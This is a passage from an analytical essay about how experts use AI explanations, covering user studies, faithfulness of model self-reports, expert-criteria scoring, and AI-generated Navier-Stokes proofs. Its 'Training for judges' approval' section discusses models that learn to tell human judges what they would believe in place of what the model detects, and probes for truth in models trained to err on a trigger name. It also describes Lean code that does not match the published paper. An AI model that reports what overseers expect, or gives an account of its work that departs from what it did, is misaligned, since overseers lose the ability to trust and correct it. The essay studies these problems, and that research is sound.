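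The two accounts disagree on whether explained recommendations were better than no help, but they agree that adding explanations did not improve decisions. Both also point to good proposals that people turned down. The overall rate of agreement with GPT-4 would not have revealed this problem. Okoone puts that rate at about 75% with or without explanations, and at 54% for people who never saw the recommendations. If an explanation makes people follow five more recommendations to reject and five fewer to pass, the overall rate stays the same, but the challenge loses good entries.

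"Wrongly rejected" here means only that four experts would have let the proposal through. They could have been wrong about some proposals, and the study did not track which projects succeeded. Even so, the panel's judgment is a reasonable standard for a screening round, which is meant to keep anything an expert would want to look at more closely.

Expertise made little difference in this trial. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports similar effects among the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. Explanations made participants 12 percentage points more likely to follow GPT-4 on subjective criteria, but made no significant difference on objective ones, such as whether a proposal meets a stated requirement. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, since a reader can look up whether a proposal meets a requirement without relying on the explanation, but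 has no similar way to check whether an idea is promising.

Making explanations less persuasive may not solve the problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared more and less persuasive explanations. People relied somewhat more on predictions that came with an explanation, but their decisions were not substantially more accurate than with predictions alone, however persuasive the explanation was. There were early signs that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

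### Good writing as a lost signal

Experts have always used shortcuts, including writing style, to decide which arguments deserve a careful reading. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science for *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal."

Some made-up numbers show what readers lose. Suppose that half the proofs a journal editor receives are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones are well written but only 20% of the unsound ones are. When she opens a well-written proof, the odds that it is sound are

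(1/1) × (80/20) = 4, or a probability of 80%

Now suppose the proofs come from language models, and 95% of them are well written whether or not they are sound. The odds become

(1/1) × (95/95) = 1, or a probability of 50%

The writing is better than before, but it no longer helps the editor choose what to read. If she keeps her old habits, she will treat every proof as 80% likely to be sound and let too many unsound ones through with a light check.

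A proof's style never guaranteed that the proof was correct. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993 to great applause, and a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took him another year to fix. But style was a signal experts could check quickly, and it worked best for screening out the kind of proof that most wastes their time.

Tao is describing his experience, and nobody seems to have measured how much the signal has weakened. Part of it may have survived. Some AI solutions, including several in First Proof, treat the hardest step too briefly, and an expert can still take that misplaced emphasis as a warning if she understands the problem well enough to know which step is hard. First Proof's separate scores for correctness and exposition could show whether better-written AI proofs are still more often right.

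People outside the field lack this defence. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the skin study, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague account gives a layperson nothing to disagree with, but it can suggest to a specialist that the writer has nothing specific to say. Developers can make the problem worse by training models to be convincing, as OpenAI deliberately did with its "sneaky" prover.

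### Comparing the remedies

None of the common remedies has strong evidence from experts working on real cases. Showing the system's confidence perhaps has the best experimental support, though the participants were crowd workers. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the system's confidence did better on all three tasks than people alone or the system alone.

A simple example shows how confidence can help without any account of the reasoning. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of cases. A system is right on 95% of the cases where it is confident and 65% of the rest, and the two kinds are equally common. The system is then also right 80% of the time overall. If the doctor follows it when it is confident and otherwise decides for herself, their combined accuracy is

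(95% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 87.5%

Showing a system's confidence helps only if that confidence matches how often the system is right. The language model that Bansal's group used for the reviews was badly calibrated, so they had to correct its scores using other reviews with known answers. Confidence scores also can't flag mistakes that the system makes with high confidence. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the system's eight errors were among the 25 least confident predictions, but the eighth was among the 25 most confident. Everyone in the experiment who saw the system's answer also saw its confidence, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the confidence.

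The case for giving experts steps they can check is the strongest, but the trial with radiologists supports it less than the overall accuracy results suggest. Radiologists who read a step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help, 7.2 points more often than those with a short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those with a list. Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. However, radiologists who read a short answer rejected wrong diagnoses as often as those who read the steps.

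GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when it wrote out its steps (80%) than when it gave a short answer (75%) or a list, judged by its first item (65%), so the radiologists who saw the steps had better advice. The advantage of the steps remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, though that left out cases where help might have made the most difference. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, as the AI systems had been in the studies that Bansal's group criticised.

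The few studies of explanations designed for checking, which Buijsman cites, are better evidence for this remedy. A step-by-step format is not enough, because the reader must also be able to check each step. For example, she can test the step "The border is irregular, so this is a melanoma" only if she can see the border and knows how irregular a harmless mole can be. In mathematics, Tao thinks that making AI systems write their proofs in a formal language would in principle solve most of the problem.

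Showing experts the next best answer, to keep them from settling on the first, has had disappointing results. Bansal's group highlighted the evidence for both of the leading answers. People seemed less inclined to follow the system's mistakes than when they saw only the case for its first choice, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. The group then showed the second case only when the system's confidence was low. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but doubting the system doesn't help much if the reader can't work out the right answer herself, and their final answers still didn't improve significantly.

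The list of five diagnoses shown to radiologists did worse. When its first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, the radiologists still gave that diagnosis 80% of the time. Spitzer's group suggests that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The wording may also have contributed. In the paper's example, the list gives reasons for GPT-4's first choice and reasons why each of the others is less likely, so it amounts to a longer argument for the first diagnosis. A fairer comparison would make the best case for each diagnosis. Okoone says the proposal-screening team wants to test something similar, with reasons both to accept and to reject.

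The last remedy is to have experts commit to a judgement before they see the system's answer. In the skin study, Xu's group randomly assigned people to decide first or to see the AI output first. Everyone then made a second decision. The accuracy of that decision did not differ significantly between the two orders, for the public or for physicians. Seeing the output first seemed to increase deference. Among physicians given written explanations, it raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points, though the researchers' definition of deference has the weakness described above. They call this "clear evidence" for letting people decide first, which is too strong given that final accuracy did not differ significantly.

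Some evidence also supports the opposite order. Spitzer's group cites research on earlier diagnostic software, which found that suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. A doctor who has already formed a hypothesis may defend it against good advice as well as bad. In the skin study, the diagnosis a primary care physician was defending would usually have been wrong.

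Deciding first also leaves a record of what the expert thought before she read the account, which is useful whether or not it improves the decision at hand. A hospital can compare those first judgements with her final ones and with later test results, and count how often she gave up a right answer after reading the system's explanation. Without that record, the hospital can't tell whether an expert agreed with the account because she checked it or because she found it persuasive.

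## Whether accounts that imitate ordinary human reasoning are good enough

Readers more easily believe an account that resembles the reasoning they would have used. Language models often produce such accounts because they learn from text people wrote. Researchers disagree about whether such an account is adequate when the model reached its answer in some other way.

### How a model added 36 and 59

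According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two parallel paths. Researchers gave it 36 + 59 and traced the features behind its answer. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that they could match to a meaning, such as "ends in 9". One path estimated the sum by combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised table, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

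Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so a method like this works whenever the rough estimate is within 5 of the true sum. Here the estimate was off by 3. An estimate of 89 would have been off by 6, and the method would have given 85, the nearest number ending in 5.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

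The schoolbook account is sound, and any reader who can add can check it. It is also partly faithful, since the model did combine 6 and 9 and use the 5. But the 9 in 95 did not come from carrying the 1, so a user who believed the account might double-check the wrong sums. A person who carries is most likely to make a mistake when there is something to carry, and would seldom get 31 + 42 wrong. A system that estimates could get it wrong if its estimate were poor.

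There was some reason to doubt that a model adds as schoolchildren do, even without looking inside it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) points out that the schoolbook method works from right to left, while language models write from left to right. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time has to write the 9 before the 5.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such help. Training on both tasks doesn't force the model's explanations to match how it calculates. The company cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artefacts.

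An account that sounds human can also be right about the model. The same researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked the model what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances and explained that it suspected pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its features for pre-eclampsia were active, and when the researchers suppressed them, its first suggestion changed to a symptom of gallbladder disease. In a third case, the model said that asking about chest pain would help tell one heart condition from another. The researchers could not determine whether it had compared the two conditions.

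### People's accounts of themselves

People also misreport their own reasoning. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected them.

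In another study from the review, people judged a job applicant after reading about her. The researchers varied the details, such as whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants were mostly wrong about which details had influenced them, except when they were judging her intelligence. But their reports closely matched the guesses of outsiders who were only asked which details would influence such a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves from shared beliefs about what usually causes what. Anthropic's suggestion about the addition is similar.

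Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard people can't meet. Lending officers and judges rely on hunches and first impressions, and often invent their reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but object to the idea that such an explanation should expose a system's inner workings.

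Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance explains it by physics and chemistry, the design stance by how a mechanism's parts work together, and the intentional stance by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, the useful explanation is that she wants to buy a house and spent too much last week. A record of her brain states would be far longer and would not help anyone decide whether her choice made sense. Officials use decision tools for work that people used to do by weighing reasons, so Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of the tools should also consist of reasons. They worry that a stricter rule would keep accurate systems out of medicine and law. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords had proposed such a rule for systems with a substantial effect on people's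 lives.

Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people mistakenly believe they understand how others make decisions. If the researchers are right, the demand for more transparency from machines than from people rests partly on an illusion, though it may still be justified.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but still wants more from them. The hidden part of human thinking varies little between people and has changed slowly, so people have long experience of the mistakes it causes. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and may go wrong in ways nobody has seen. Hill adds that believable reasons given after the fact could hide such failures, including new forms of discrimination. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic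 and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation that call for one.

Hill's reply is convincing where the reader has to anticipate mistakes. Pupils who say they carried the 1 probably did, because a teacher showed them how, but two language models may give that same explanation after adding in quite different ways. Researchers can also change one detail of the question and rerun the model, or suppress one of its features, and they can't do either with a judge. If they apply only the human standard, they give up evidence that they could often collect with little effort.

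Zerilli and colleagues mainly discuss what to tell people affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. Experts may need a different explanation. The draft European data-protection guidance they quote says that a complex mathematical explanation isn't generally relevant, but recommends giving one where experts need it to verify how the decision process works.

### What people ask for in an explanation

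The computer scientist Tim Miller brought together research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in 2019 to find out how people explain things to each other. Four of his findings have been especially influential in explainable AI:

- Explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.
- They are selective. People mention one or two causes out of many and don't expect a complete list.
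- Causes matter more than probabilities. "Most patients like this have it" is usually less satisfying than an account of what is producing the symptoms.
- They are social. The explainer chooses what to include according to what the listener already believes.

Suppose a doctor asks why a system diagnosed pneumonia instead of heart failure. "She has a fever" may be the best reply, since the patient's cough and breathlessness fit both diagnoses. But the reply doesn't help if the doctor was thinking of a blood clot in the lung, which can also cause a fever. It also doesn't show which findings the system left out, or whether any of them counted against pneumonia.

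Miller's evidence is largely about the explanations people tend to give and expect in everyday life. It doesn't establish that experts will make better decisions with explanations of this kind. Even laypeople don't always prefer them. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave laypeople stories about automated decisions, such as a refused loan, with six styles of explanation. Some compared the person with someone who had received the opposite decision, some with the person's own past, and one listed all the causes. The contrastive explanations were not generally the ones people preferred or understood best. Preferences varied with the reader and the kind of decision.

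A contrastive explanation does have one practical advantage for a reader who wants to check it, because she can take away the supposed cause and see whether the difference disappears. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, use this idea for AI planning programs. One of their examples is a delivery that takes longer with Truck 2 than with Truck 1. "Truck 2 takes a longer route" is true but only describes the difference. The cause is a weight limit on a bridge. To confirm this, the program removes the limit, plans both deliveries again, and calculates

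convergence = 1 − (difference between the plans without the limit ÷ original difference)

If the two deliveries originally took 40 and 60 minutes and both take 40 minutes without the limit, the convergence is 1 − 0/20 = 1, and the limit accounts for the whole difference. If Truck 2 still took 50 minutes without the limit, the convergence would be 1 − 10/20 = 0.5, and something else would account for the other half.

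Krarup and colleagues asked 20 people, most of them presumably not planning specialists, to explain differences of this kind. The participants did so by picking out details of the problem whose removal would reduce the difference. A program can therefore explain a difference the way a reader would and still test the explanation. The test shows that the bridge makes Truck 2 slower. It doesn't show how the planner searched for its route, but a dispatcher would seldom need to know that.

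### Emulating experts in the 1980s

Designers of expert systems had already argued about whether their programs should think like people, and Slatter's *Cognitive Emulation in Expert System Design* reviews the arguments. Supporters pointed out that the programs depended on knowledge from human experts anyway. They also hoped that imitating human thinking would make programs easier to understand and so help them commercially, because technically successful systems such as MYCIN had not been accepted in daily use.

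Opponents saw no reason to copy human weaknesses, such as forgetting things and combining uncertain evidence badly. A program that copied an expert exactly could not improve on her, but one group had already used machine learning to produce rules that diagnosed soybean diseases better than rules obtained from an expert. Some systems also had to combine knowledge from several specialists, and nobody can sensibly average the ways that different people think.

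Slatter rejects both extremes and recommends emulating only selected parts of human thinking, mainly where formal methods fail and psychologists understand the process well enough to model it. He also describes a compromise in which the program stores knowledge in the most efficient form and translates it into a more natural one for the user, who therefore sees a reconstructed account.

His comparison of programs with human experts raises another problem for emulation. Experts seldom explain a conclusion as MYCIN did, by reporting the rules they used. They may justify it from the principles of their subject or rationalise it afterwards. A program can therefore imitate how experts think without imitating how they explain, or the reverse. Designers in the 1980s mostly had to build both abilities by hand. A language model can learn how experts explain from their writing, whether or not it has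 learned to solve problems as they do.

### What an expert needs the account to mention

Ordinary human reasoning may also be the wrong kind to imitate when the reader is an expert. In 1981 the psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser asked physics doctoral students and undergraduates to sort textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems that looked alike, such as those with springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students, who served as the experts, grouped problems by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy.

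The difference affects what a reader can check. Suppose a block starts from rest and slides down a slope of height h without friction. Its energy of position turns into energy of motion:

mgh = ½mv², so v = √(2gh)

Here m is the block's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and v is the speed at the bottom. A model might explain its answer by writing that this is a sloping-plane problem, and the speed at the bottom of a sloping plane is √(2gh). A beginner would find this easy to follow, and the answer is right. But the account leaves out the condition that makes it right. If the slope has angle θ and the friction between it and the block has coefficient μ, the speed is

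v = √(2gh(1 − μ ÷ tan θ))

On a 45-degree slope with μ = 0.2, the block arrives about 11% slower than it would without friction. "Friction is negligible, so energy is conserved" is as short as the first explanation and shows an engineer what to check. It also works for a pendulum, which looks nothing like a slope.

### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026), in *T-FIX*, tried to measure whether models' explanations mention what experts consider important. They call this expert alignment and treat it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. Their seven tasks come from three fields:

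- In medicine, models predict sepsis from patient records and cardiac arrest from heart traces, and identify which areas are safe to cut in gallbladder surgery.
- In cosmology, they estimate properties of the universe from maps of its matter, and classify exploding stars and other objects from changes in their light.
- In psychology, they judge the politeness of conversations in four languages and the emotion in Reddit comments.

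Ten specialists helped set the criteria. To save them time, an AI research tool first searched the literature and drafted a list for each task. The specialists then removed, added and revised items. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 increases the risk.

The scoring is automatic. A language model breaks each explanation into separate claims, discards those that are unsupported or irrelevant, and groups the rest by criterion. It then rates how well each group matches its criterion, giving 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. Each claim receives the best rating of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims receive 0. The score is the average over all n claims:

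score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ n

Suppose an explanation of a sepsis prediction contains four claims. The claim about the patient's age fully matches a criterion and scores 1. A vague remark about her temperature partially matches one and scores 0.5, while remarks about her mood and the hospital match none and score 0 each. The explanation's score is the average, 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 100 examples of each task. When they asked for an explanation without special instructions, the models' average scores were:

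| Task | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Politeness | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Maps of matter | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Exploding stars | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sepsis | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The models did worst on the three medical tasks. Asking them to reason step by step, question their own reasoning or divide the problem into smaller questions did not generally help.

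Higher explanation scores did not reliably go with more accurate answers, and most of the correlations were small or statistically insignificant. GPT-5-mini's explanations scored highest on exploding stars, which Havaldar and colleagues list among the tasks it performed poorly on, and lowest on sepsis, which they list among its better tasks. They conclude that today's high-performing models don't appear to rely on expert reasoning.

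The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because T-FIX grades only what a model wrote. A model could rely on a patient's age and not mention it, or mention it without using it. The results do show that an explanation containing many of the right professional considerations is poor evidence that the answer is correct.

The scoring also rewards leaving things out. An explanation of a sepsis prediction that consists only of "the patient is 72" can score 1 because its one claim matches a criterion, even if the record also shows dangerously low blood pressure. Havaldar and colleagues measured how widely GPT-5-mini drew on the criteria across all the examples of a task, and it tended to perform better on tasks where it used them more evenly. But an expert deciding about one patient needs to know what is missing from the explanation for that patient, so a better score for her would also count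 the relevant criteria it omits.

Other limits are easier to fix. Only a few specialists reviewed the criteria for each field. Doctoral students in machine learning did most of the formal checking of the scoring, using 35 examples. The specialists also reviewed some claims, however, and largely agreed with the ratings.

### Training for judges' approval

If developers rewarded models for explanations that specialists approve of, T-FIX scores would probably rise. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave a reason to worry about this kind of training in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit.

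"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the footage would look normal. The system's internal calculations might still reflect the theft, so the owners train a second program, called a reporter, to read those calculations and answer whether the diamond is still there. They reward the reporter for answers that human judges consider correct.

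Two different reporters could do well in this training. The direct translator reports what the system's calculations indicate about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. As long as the judges are right, both give the same answers and receive the same reward.

Mistakes by the judges make the problem worse because training on their labels then favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If they label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator agrees with them 980 times and a perfect human simulator agrees 1,000 times. The owners could use only cases they are sure about, but then the training would not cover any case in which the system has detected something that people can't see, which is when they most need the reporter.

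Christiano and colleagues were writing about answers to factual questions, but their argument also applies to accounts of reasoning. A teacher would give full marks to Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, and would probably mark down an accurate report of the rough estimates and last digits Claude actually used. Similarly, suppose a system detects cancer from a texture in scans that no radiologist has noticed. Radiologists grading its explanations would rate "the border is irregular" above a description of the texture. The explanations would be least faithful where the system had discovered something new.

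### Replies to the argument

The report describes a bad case in which training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that this usually happens, but they wanted a training method that would work even then. One hopeful reply is that imitating a person's beliefs takes a lot of computation, so developers could favour the direct translator by penalising reporters that compute too much. Christiano and colleagues answered that if a system represents the world very differently from people, translating its calculations could take even more computation than simulating a judge.

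Developers can also improve the judges, for example by giving them more time, better instruments and help from other AI systems. A human simulator would then be wrong in fewer cases, but it would still be wrong about facts that even the assisted judges would miss.

Others have tried to do without judges. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked inside language models for a signal that behaves like truth. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so if the signal gives the statement a probability p and its negation a probability q, the two should add up to 1. Their method adjusts the signal to make

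(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

as small as possible. The second part discourages it from settling on 0.5 for everything. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 the total is 0.01, but with p = q = 0.5 it is 0.25. Averaged over several models and sets of questions, the signal was about 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

However, a person's beliefs can obey the same rule, so a signal for what someone thinks would also satisfy it. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that when they added a character's opinion to the text, the method could pick out that opinion instead of the truth.

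Alex Mallen and colleagues reported a more encouraging result the same year. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, then trained probes to find the right answers in the models' activations. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This suggests that a method trained on questions people can answer may still work on questions somewhat beyond their ability. But the researchers could check the results because they had introduced the errors themselves and knew the right answers to the harder questions too. Nobody can do this for a question that only the system can answer.

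### What each purpose requires

A beginner learning addition should get the schoolbook account, which gives her a method that works for numbers of any length. A faithful description of Claude's features would only confuse her. A physics student needs accounts that also mention principles, or she may learn to recognise slopes without learning when energy is conserved. In both cases the teacher should present the account as a way to solve the problem, or the student may think she has learned how the system works.

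An account in ordinary human terms is good enough for checking a result if it includes everything the conclusion depends on. Adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 shows that the answer is 95, even if the model used another method. The engineer's version has to state the assumption that friction is negligible. Even when the reasoning is familiar, a doctor checking a diagnosis still has to look beyond the account for findings it left out.

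Someone who has to correct a system needs a faithful account of its reasoning, even if that account is strange. An engineer who believed Claude's claim that it added 36 and 59 by carrying might respond to wrong sums by training it on more examples of carrying, when the fault was in its estimates. A human-sounding explanation may still suggest where to look, as it did in the pre-eclampsia case, but the engineer has to test it by changing the input or the model's features.

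Imitating existing explanations makes it harder to extend knowledge, because it favours what readers already believe. Schut and colleagues avoided this by taking their chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations and teaching them through positions. The addition example contains a similar small discovery. Anyone who can estimate a sum to within 5 and add the last digits can find the exact answer without carrying. Claude's explanation didn't mention this method, and researchers found it only by looking inside the model.

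## Mathematical proofs that are verified but not yet understood

In most fields, an expert who can't follow a system's reasoning also has to worry that its answer is wrong. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid that worry, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof before anyone understands it. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their staff announced several such proofs, some of them for the most famous problems in mathematics. Many mathematicians believed the results but complained that they had learned very little from the proofs.

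### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1976 with the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours.

Proving that six colours are enough for any map takes a few sentences. Euler's formula implies that every map has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. If we remove that country and colour the rest, its neighbours use at most five colours, so one of the six is free when we put it back. We can colour the rest the same way, removing one country at a time until only six are left, and each of those can have its own colour.

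A reader who has followed this argument can use it elsewhere. On the surface of a doughnut, for example, every map has a country with at most six neighbours, so the same argument shows that seven colours are enough.

The argument fails with four colours, because a country's neighbours may already use all four. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois instead listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that this map couldn't contain any of them, which took far too many steps for a person to repeat.

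In 2005 Georges Gonthier at Microsoft Research completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in Coq, a language similar to Lean. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem but didn't make the proof easier to learn from. Terence Tao thinks mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on a series of interviews.

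### Thurston on what mathematicians want

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with whether the proof was correct. He thought mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. In his view, they aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems is only one part of that.

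His example was the derivative, which students learn as a precisely defined limit. A mathematician also thinks of it as the slope of a curve, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols, and what the curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. These ideas agree wherever they all apply, but each suggests different things to try. A person who knew only the definition could check proofs about derivatives but would find it hard to invent one.

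Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He published them faster than he explained the ideas behind them, writing tersely for readers who already knew the background. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought he would soon leave little to prove. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the ideas around his theorems, and others were able to join the work.

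This is one man's account of his own career, and people can leave a field for other reasons. But it suggests that unexplained results can do some harm even when they are all correct.

### A 166-page answer about fluids

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach a moment when the equations give part of it an infinite speed, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that a blow-up would mean people can't always treat a fluid as one continuous substance, but would not change how water moves.

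OpenAI's agents found a blow-up for a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, which is one of the versions the prize allows. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. The Lean proof compiled, so few mathematicians thought the result was wrong.

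James Maynard of Oxford, however, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that it didn't explain which parts were important, which were routine, or how an idea in one place fed into another. He thought the manuscript could help the field after serious rewriting.

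Mathematicians had expected someone to solve this problem soon, so the answer alone was worth less to them than the method. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said deeper insight into the equations would probably yield new tools for understanding complicated flows. Knowing that a blow-up exists doesn't provide those tools.

Buckmaster had the same trouble with a proof of his own. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI systems to prove a blow-up for related equations and checked the proof in Lean on 22 August. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster called the AI's write-up "the most horrendous" he had seen and meant to rewrite it. OpenAI's plans pushed him into publishing early. He told NPR that he still wasn't happy with the papers but that the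 introduction contained all the key ideas. He could at least write that introduction because he and Alpöge had spent about a year on the problem.

The specialists gave NPR these opinions two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Readers often need months to understand a difficult human proof, so the specialists' comments are evidence that the proof is badly written but don't show that they are unable to understand the argument.

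### What a Lean check guarantees

The part of Lean that checks proofs is a small program called the kernel. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A successful check therefore establishes that the statement, as someone has written it in Lean, follows from Lean's axioms. It leaves at least three things open:

- whether the statement says what people mean by the theorem
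- whether a paper published with the code gives the same argument, or even a correct one
- why the theorem is true

Small details can change the meaning of a statement. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). A program could therefore prove that a − b is never negative, which is false of ordinary subtraction. A reader who didn't notice the declaration would think that Lean had verified a false statement.

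A programmer can also cheat in Lean by writing the word "sorry" to skip a step, or by adding the desired conclusion as a new axiom. Reviewers can find both with a simple search. Bugs in the kernel are harder to rule out, but several groups have written their own checkers in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another.

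### A paper and a formal proof that do not match

On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's Lean code did not follow its Navier-Stokes paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple example of how this can happen. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a bad proof that factorises the expression as

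(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 this equals −1, but the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A person who heard only that the proof had passed in Lean would think the written version was right.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI system translating a proof keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. The kernel doesn't compare that version with the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

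They then describe two mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. One concerns an estimate of how rough an output function can be, given a limit on the roughness of the input function that produces it. Mathematicians measure roughness by derivatives. To control m derivatives of the output, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5.

The difference comes from splitting the function into waves of different frequencies. Let k be the size of a wave's frequency. Taking m derivatives of the output multiplies the wave by about kᵐ, and the operation that produces the output can multiply it by another k. A limit on the input's derivatives makes high-frequency waves small, which gives

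paper: kᵐ × k ÷ kᵐ⁺⁴ = 1/k³

Lean: kᵐ × k ÷ kᵐ⁺⁵ = 1/k⁴

The number of waves with frequency near k grows in proportion to k, so the totals behave like the sums of 1/k² and 1/k³, which are both finite. By this rough calculation, the paper's estimate is right, and it is stronger than the one in Lean because it assumes less. The Lean proof evidently reaches the final theorem without it, but anyone who wants to use the stronger estimate in other work has only the paper's argument for it.

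The other mismatch is larger. The paper bounds the effect of pressure using one measure of the flow. The Lean code proves its bound using an additional measure and a substantially different argument, which avoids a theorem that the paper cites. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the problem is unlikely to be fatal and that the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two distinct proofs. If so, the company had published a paper whose proof nobody had verified, alongside a verified Lean proof that hardly anyone could read.

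Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that Hansen's team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the mismatch. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the differences in a little over three minutes. That is promising, but the researchers revealed in their questions that they suspected a mistranslation. They would also have to ask about passages that do match to find out how often the model raises false alarms.

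Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can solve the problem. They relate the ambiguities in mathematical writing to tasks harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve for every program. This limits what a developer can promise about all possible texts, but people can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, as the team did.

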